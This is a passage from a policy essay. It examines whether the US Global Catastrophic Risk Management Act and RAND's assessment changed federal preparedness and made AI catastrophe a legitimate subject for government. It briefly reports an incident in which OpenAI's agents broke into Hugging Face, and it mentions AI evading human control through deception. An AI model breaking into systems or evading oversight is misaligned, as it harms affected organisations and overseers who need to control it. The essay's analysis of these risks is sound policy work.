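It is also unclear which federal agency would take charge of an AI emergency. FEMA does much of its work under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), incidents under that law include natural disasters and any fire, flood or explosion, regardless of its cause. An AI-assisted attack that blew up a chemical plant would fit this description, but the failure of the country's payment systems might not.

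The president alone decides whether to issue a declaration, and the kinds of events that qualify have changed before. In 1978, President Carter used an earlier law, which covered any "other catastrophe," to declare an emergency over chemical waste that had leaked into homes at Love Canal, in New York. Congress later replaced that law's definitions, but the COVID-19 pandemic still received a declaration under the Stafford Act.

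FEMA can also help without such a declaration if the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security asks. It did so 11 times in 2022 and 2023. FEMA would therefore have some legal authority to respond to an AI emergency, but officials might lose time deciding who was in charge and which money they could spend. The Act offers a chance to settle this in advance, because it requires the Secretary to recommend any additional powers that agencies need to carry out the civilian strategy.

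### What the government has done

RAND's assessment is the only product of the Act that is easy to find. Web and news searches for the Act turn up no announcement that the department or FEMA has completed any of the later steps.

| Duty under the Act | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coordinate an assessment | RAND's assessment, published in October 2024 |
| Report to Congress by December 2023 | No report found apart from RAND's |
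| Add a civilian strategy to the federal emergency plans | None found |
| Hold a national exercise to test the strategy | None found |
| Recommend preparations and new powers to Congress | None found |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | None found |

The work may still have happened. The Act does not require publication, so the Secretary may have sent a report privately to the four congressional committees, and a strategy might exist under another name. An unannounced national exercise is harder to imagine, because it would involve many agencies and probably some states.

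The Act sets no date for the strategy, so even if nothing has happened since the assessment, the department may have missed only one deadline, the one for the first report to Congress.

Willis and colleagues offered their research agenda as advice, so no agency has to account for it. It is unclear whether the government has funded anything like it. RAND paid for the 26 games on economic and social disruption with its own money, including gifts and investment income, so at least that part of the follow-up did not depend on federal funding.

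#### Why the department might have stalled

The OECD's study of how the department handles emerging risks suggests reasons for the lack of visible progress. It found no unified process for identifying such risks and connecting them to plans and budgets, and no office responsible for assessing risk across all of homeland security. An official said leaders may be reluctant to take on a new risk without extra resources, because "failure could result in blame." The Act authorized no money and gave the Secretary almost no new authority, so it did little to overcome that reluctance.

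The department was also slow. It had worked with RAND on a pilot project to assess emerging risks, and the official said that ten papers had taken three to four years. AI develops quickly, but the assessment itself came out 22 months after the Act became law.

The OECD found no exercise that tested how officials would respond to the emergence of a new risk, rather than to damage from an incident. This is a serious gap for AI, because the most useful decisions might come before any damage, when a developer first reports that a model has behaved dangerously. The interviews took place in September and October 2024, so they can't show what the department did with the assessment. But the Act was almost two years old by then, and the OECD's account of US preparations does not mention it.

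The department's Science and Technology Directorate, which sponsored the assessment, had a program on emerging risks whose first subjects included hostile uses of AI, AI-generated fakes and swarms of autonomous machines. The OECD cites AI as a case where attention from top leaders got results, because President Biden's 2023 executive order led the Secretary and other agency heads to act.

Kalra and Lathrop had also relied on that order. It required some developers to share safety test results with the government and directed several departments to assess the danger AI posed to critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, about three months after RAND published the assessment. The revocation removed the main presidential instruction to work on AI safety. The Act remained in force, since only Congress can repeal it, but it doesn't mention AI and was a poor substitute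 for the order.

### FEMA since 2025

FEMA would have to lead the exercise and help write the strategy, but its future has been in doubt since January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump suggested dissolving the agency in its current form and set up a council to review it. Members of Congress have made proposals ranging from making FEMA an independent, cabinet-level agency to abolishing it. In February 2025, GAO, Congress's audit office, added the delivery of federal disaster assistance to its list of high-risk government programs.

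The review council reported on May 7, 2026. In a briefing five days later, the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) summarized the federal expectation as "States own disasters," with help from FEMA only for "truly significant events." It also listed cuts to FEMA's response force, changes in FEMA's leadership and 118 days of shutdowns at the Department of Homeland Security. These could plausibly explain a delay in a long-range planning project, though nobody has publicly given them as the reason.

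Some of the council's direction was favorable to the Act. Nevada's summary includes an emphasis on emerging threats and continuity of government, and an agency that left ordinary storms to the states might have more time for catastrophes.

In September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum redefining emergency management. Gardner (2026) reported in *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission* that the term now means "the strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property, and continuity of operations." The definition omits recovery, which the Congressional Research Service counts as part of FEMA's core mission. The memorandum can't cancel duties Congress imposed, but it may influence which duties FEMA's staff treat as urgent.

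The Act partly calls for greater self-reliance. According to the U.S. Code, the strategy must promote personal and local readiness and "non-reliance on government relief" after a catastrophe. But the strategy must also work when state and local governments have largely stopped functioning. In that situation, a federal plan that relied on the states to manage their own disasters would fail.

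## Did the assessment make AI catastrophe a legitimate subject for government?

The assessment mostly did not, because US officials were already discussing AI catastrophe, and President Biden had issued orders about it, before RAND published the assessment in October 2024. Few people seem to have cited the AI chapter since, and the surge of political interest in 2026 had other causes. The Act has a somewhat better claim to having done so, because it created a duty that outlasts any one president, though that duty doesn't mention AI.

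### What legitimacy would look like

A subject is legitimate for government in a weak sense if officials can raise it without looking foolish, and in a stronger sense if someone has to work on it, with a budget, whoever is in power. In the United States, AI catastrophe has, roughly speaking, only the weak kind of legitimacy.

If the assessment changed how officials thought about AI, people should have cited it in hearings, bills, agency guidance and budget requests, including some people who don't work on AI safety. It would also have to have been published before officials came to see AI catastrophe as a legitimate subject.

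### The case in its favor

Republicans and Democrats sponsored the Act together in both chambers. It has outlasted the main presidential action on AI safety, Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked less than 15 months after it was issued. No president can revoke the Act or the requirement to repeat the assessment every ten years.

That duty depends on the agencies that have to carry it out. In August 2026, GAO found that a hiring freeze and other steps had left FEMA at risk of "critically low staffing levels" in a major disaster (Frank, 2026). FEMA may not have enough people for the next big hurricane, so it is unlikely to assign many of them to AI.

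HSOAC, the RAND center that did the work, doesn't build or sell AI, which is an advantage in a debate where people often accuse one another of self-interest. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave a few companies in control. Klippenstein, who recounts the quarrel, thinks LeCun may well be right about their motives but has an interest of his own. LeCun champions models that anyone can download and run, and a licensing law would hit those models hardest. HSOAC's researchers, who spend most of their time on disaster planning and government purchasing, have no side in this dispute.

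Taxpayers also paid for the assessment, whereas much of the other work that brings AI catastrophe to policymakers' attention depends on donors who already care about the subject. The Future of Life Institute funded the long report by the Federation of American Scientists. Founders Pledge helped launch Global Shield, which promotes the Act, and also supported *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), a report on managing AI risk from the think tank CNAS. CNAS says it keeps sole control over its findings, but a skeptical official could still easily discount them because of the funding.

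Covering AI in the same volume as volcanoes and asteroids may also help legitimize the subject, because a FEMA planner who would never open a paper from an AI safety group might read the 16 pages on AI there. The chapter's skepticism doesn't make the subject less legitimate. RAND's study would have been advocacy if it could only have concluded that AI was terrifying. Asteroids are accepted as a legitimate subject for NASA even though a large impact is very unlikely in any given century.

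### RAND's own independence

Some members of Congress had doubts about RAND. The House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's new AI Safety Institute, with concerns about how the safety institute would fund outside organizations and how open it would be about the awards. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* connects the letter to RAND's advisory role in Biden's executive order and to its ties with technology billionaires and the effective altruism movement, whose donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement, had given RAND millions of dollars for work on AI.

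There is no sign that this money paid for the assessment. Willis and colleagues name the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate as the sponsor, give the task order number, and list no philanthropic funder. RAND's Homeland Security Research Division did the work. The centers on AI security and the geopolitics of AGI belong to a different division, Global and Emerging Risks.

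The separation wasn't complete. RAND's president advised the team, and Jeff Alstott and Sella Nevo, who both work on AI at RAND, put it in touch with other scholars of catastrophic risk. But in the AI chapter, Kalra and Lathrop saw no compelling evidence for the danger that worries the donors most, which is hard to explain if the donors were paying for an alarming report.

### AI catastrophe already had official standing

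Government documents had mentioned AI catastrophe for more than three years when RAND published.

| Date | Step | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* | "Runaway AI" in a list of existential threats |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | A duty on developers of very powerful models to report safety tests |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
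| December 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum | A session on "doomsday scenarios" |
| March 2024 | Study commissioned by the State Department | A comparison with weapons of mass destruction |

The executive order is the most important of these. It defined the models it covered partly by their potential for "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. A presidential order had therefore addressed loss of control a year before Kalra and Lathrop set it aside.

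Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction along with the heads of leading AI companies, though it was not a government document. The statement came out four months before RAND's team ran its literature search, but Michael Vermeer's article in Scientific American misdates it to 2024, around the time of the assessment. RAND was mostly the one influenced, since its AI chapter relies on the executive order and mentions the statement.

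The Senate had also heard from skeptics, including Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, submitted to the December forum, Omaar (2023) argued that claims about developers "playing God" were misleading and discussed how policymakers should deal with existential risk from AI. By inviting someone to argue that the danger was exaggerated, senators were already treating it as a normal subject of policy.

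The State Department's study is the closest precedent for RAND's, because it was also a contractor's work and not the department's own view. Its writers, at the company Gladstone AI, were much more alarmed than Kalra and Lathrop. They blamed competition among the leading laboratories for many of the risks and warned that policymakers were running out of time to introduce safeguards. The insurance publication Claims Journal (2024) reported on the study, so the subject was reaching people well outside AI safety.

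Official interest in AI catastrophe was still limited in places. Before the assessment appeared, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which had approved the Act, held a hearing at which an opening statement complained that Congress had paid less attention to "so-called catastrophic risks" than to other AI dangers. Alstott gave the committee six proposals for federal action, beginning with a requirement on large computing clusters that could train powerful AI. In June 2024, CNAS (2024) was still asking officials, companies and journalists not to confuse "catastrophic" and "existential" risk. A careful federal study could have been useful to all these people, and may have been, but there is little public evidence that it was.

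### Who has cited the assessment?

RAND's newsletter *Policy Currents* led with the study on October 31, 2024, under the title *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*. The longest public response appears to be the essay by Pielke, who called the assessment "well done" and wrote almost entirely about climate change.

Pielke praised the assessment mainly because the authors did not call climate change an existential risk. He quoted their finding that its worst effects might be devastating locally or regionally without amounting to a global catastrophe. He thought they were probably politically smart not to mention that the US president and several agencies had called climate change existential. AI appears in his table of all six hazards, but he didn't discuss it further. One of his readers regretted that Congress had left out solar storms, and another wondered whether Congress could now take a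 less urgent view of climate legislation.

He did suggest updating the assessment every year or two, which matters a great deal for AI. A ten-year cycle suits supervolcanoes, but the evidence on AI was already going out of date when RAND published. The closest thing to the update he wanted is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a review that first appeared in January 2025. It came from outside RAND, though RAND was one of the organizations that reviewed it.

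Pielke also admired RAND's distance from political appointees, in contrast to the National Climate Assessment, which the White House had organized. RAND was indeed separate from them, but a little less independent than he suggests. The department and FEMA chose the six subjects together, and Cass Sunstein, then serving in the department, advised the team.

Web and news searches found no congressional testimony, bill or federal budget request that relies on the AI chapter. The closest example is Jared Brown of Global Shield's May 2025 testimony to the Senate banking committee about the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give itself priority when it buys from private industry in an emergency. In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Brown (2025) cited the Act as evidence that Congress took catastrophic risks seriously. He named nuclear war, pandemics,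 terrorism, hurricanes and earthquakes, but did not mention AI or RAND's study, even though his organization had held a summit on carrying out the Act a month before the study came out.

The hearing was about industrial supplies, so Brown had little reason to cite a chapter on AI. Officials may also have read the assessment without citing it, or been briefed on it privately, and a web search wouldn't show either. Still, Brown's testimony is what one would expect if people were using the Act to show that catastrophes in general deserved attention, but not using RAND's findings to show anything about AI.

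The Department of Homeland Security was already overseeing other work on AI risk. Federal agencies had to use its guidance to assess the dangers of AI to infrastructure such as water and energy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published seven weeks after RAND's assessment, found that the guidance didn't have agencies fully measure the probability of an attack or how much harm it could cause. GAO treated the missing probabilities as a fault to fix, though RAND had deliberately left them out of its own assessment.

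Later policy papers are more likely to draw on other work. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 briefing for policymakers covers the same subject, AI and global risk, but none of its 14 endnotes cites the assessment. Gruetzemacher cites at least four RAND publications on AI, including the extinction study and the guidance on loss-of-control emergencies. These newer works address AI directly. The assessment's AI chapter marks recovery "not applicable," so it is of little use to a researcher who wants to know how to stop a runaway system.

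RAND's name carries weight with people outside the field. In October 2026 Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, was looking for someone he could trust on existential risk after writing a skeptical post about it. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* describes how a friend sent him a recent RAND paper on AI to show that the risks were real. Marshall found many of the paper's assumptions hard to follow but thought its proposals sensible. The paper was not the federal assessment, which was two years old by then.

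Abroad, two organizations outside AI safety took an interest. An Argentine defense university relayed RAND's summary on a page titled *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, but only passed on the findings. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales responded to the Act rather than the assessment, recommending that Spanish-speaking countries consider similar laws.

#### A citation that plays the risk down

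Klippenstein makes the clearest use of the AI findings, citing them to argue that the risk of extinction from AI is overblown. He notes that RAND is "not a dovish institution," so its calm about AI should count for more. He also quotes Kalra and Lathrop, who compare AI to added "entropy and chaos," to support his view that AI mostly worsens familiar threats.

This is a fair summary of the amplifier thesis, but the passage isn't very reassuring. Klippenstein treats the absence of superintelligence as good news. Kalra and Lathrop, however, also write there that the chaos "does not require the development of superintelligent or supercapable AI," so officials have reason to worry before superintelligence exists.

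But his reading was predictable, because an official-looking study that dismisses loss of control for the next 30 years is useful to anyone who wants the government to leave the subject alone. If the assessment had any effect on how seriously people take AI takeover, it may well have made them take it less seriously.

### How AI catastrophe reached politicians in 2025 and 2026

RAND took the subject to Congress again within five months, but with different research. In March 2025 Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon." According to The Washington Times (2025), his example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim couldn't launch one in return. He was concerned with which country would get AGI first. That question probably fits a defense committee's interests better than a literature review of six hazards.

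Lieu and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere at a smaller meeting on AGI, which the Federation of American Scientists described in January 2026 (FAS, 2026). The participants discussed warning signs of more autonomous AI and "no-regrets" steps that would be worth taking even if loss of control never happened.

Legislation moved more slowly. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that Congress had not enacted any law giving the government broad authority over AI. That September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025)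 lists the bill among its references.

The big change came in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned. Coxon said he left partly because AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the growing alarm to his resignation. It also reports that AI stocks fell worldwide after the leaders of some of the largest companies called for slowing development.

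Politicians responded within days:

- Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a standard lawyers call a duty of care. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
- Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
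- Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, covered.

In these proposals, senators put the Commerce and Energy departments in charge, or in Sanders's case a department that did not yet exist, rather than Homeland Security or FEMA. If Congress had come to see AI catastrophe as a matter for the Act's process, at least some of the proposals would probably have built on that process.

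The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies didn't mention the assessment either when they wrote to the Senate that month. Their letter (ARI, 2026) described the risks from advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential," citing that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence. Such evidence probably persuades politicians more easily than a chapter on deep uncertainty, because it involves identifiable people and companies.

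Egan and colleagues had already asked for an interagency group on AI and national security that would report to Congress on new risks and policy options regularly, rather than once a decade. The Act doesn't provide for this.

Attention to AI threats grew, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. By the autumn of 2026, a senator could talk about AI killing everyone without much embarrassment, but no federal official had a new legal power to prevent it.

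The pressure was not only on Congress. Technology executives urged the United Nations to act that same September, as Barrett reported.

Scientists had meanwhile treated loss of control as a more established subject than Kalra and Lathrop did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* devotes a section to assessing that risk, alongside ordinary subjects such as system testing.

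### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics want AI catastrophe to have less official standing because they think it takes attention from the harm AI already does. The Federation of American Scientists lists "policymaker distraction" among the concerns of people who regard AI as mostly a mirage, along with fraud, premature deployment and wasted investment. People who hold that view would see a federal report that puts AI beside nuclear war as adding to the distraction.

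This objection does not fit the AI chapter well. Most of the chapter's examples are present harms, such as biased face-analysis software, divisive social media feeds and invented legal precedents, because people have already observed them. RAND also raised present concerns at a 2024 event on catastrophic AI risk, where Jonathan Welburn spoke about AI worsening inequality.

Experts don't seem to divide the subject in two either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts over several rounds, found that they ranked false information and the centralization of power among the most important risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 percent.

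Those percentages are less shocking than they look, because the threshold was low. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count, and $100 billion is a hundredth of the financial threshold that Willis and colleagues considered. But the low threshold supports the reply to the critics, since ordinary fraud or a run of bad automated decisions could cost $100 billion without any new kind of machine.

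The critics have a better case on legislation. According to Stan, the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. If those laws protect people from deepfakes or unsafe chatbots for children, for example, Congress could give up protection against present harm in exchange for protection against catastrophe. ARI and its allies, including Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, asked senators not to do this. Yet even they left extra rules on children's chatbots out of their minimum demands. They wrote that such measures "deserve Congress's attention," which suggests they thought the rules could wait.

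### Does a list of hazards hide who builds AI?

Listing AI beside asteroids and supervolcanoes can make it look like a natural hazard, when companies are choosing to build it and spending heavily to do so faster. Egan and colleagues call managing AI risk "a public problem in private hands." They report that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, and that private owners hold almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States.

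People also cause nuclear war and climate change, and nobody thinks that including them on the list excuses anyone. Willis and colleagues write that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "depends on human decisions about the safety and use of AI systems." They also list a pause in development, which makes sense only if people are developing the hazard.

I think the objection survives this reply, though in a weaker form.

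It is unclear whose "human decisions" are meant, and none of the five recommendations was aimed at the companies that make most of them. The comparison with nuclear war fails for the same reason. A government that wants to lower the risk of nuclear war can start with its own arsenal. But as the Federation of American Scientists points out, many of the important actors in AI are private, which makes it harder to regulate than technologies that began inside government. To lower the risk from AI, officials need power over private actors' work, which the Act doesn't give them.

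The choice of agency also affects which solutions people consider. FEMA prepares for and responds to disasters, so an assessment written partly for FEMA naturally leads to plans, exercises and stockpiles. The signatories of the September letter wanted binding standards and independent audits before companies release their models. The RAND paper that Marshall's friend sent him was closer to that position. As Marshall summarized it, developers should show new systems are safe before building or releasing them, and publicly accountable institutions should have a say in the decision.
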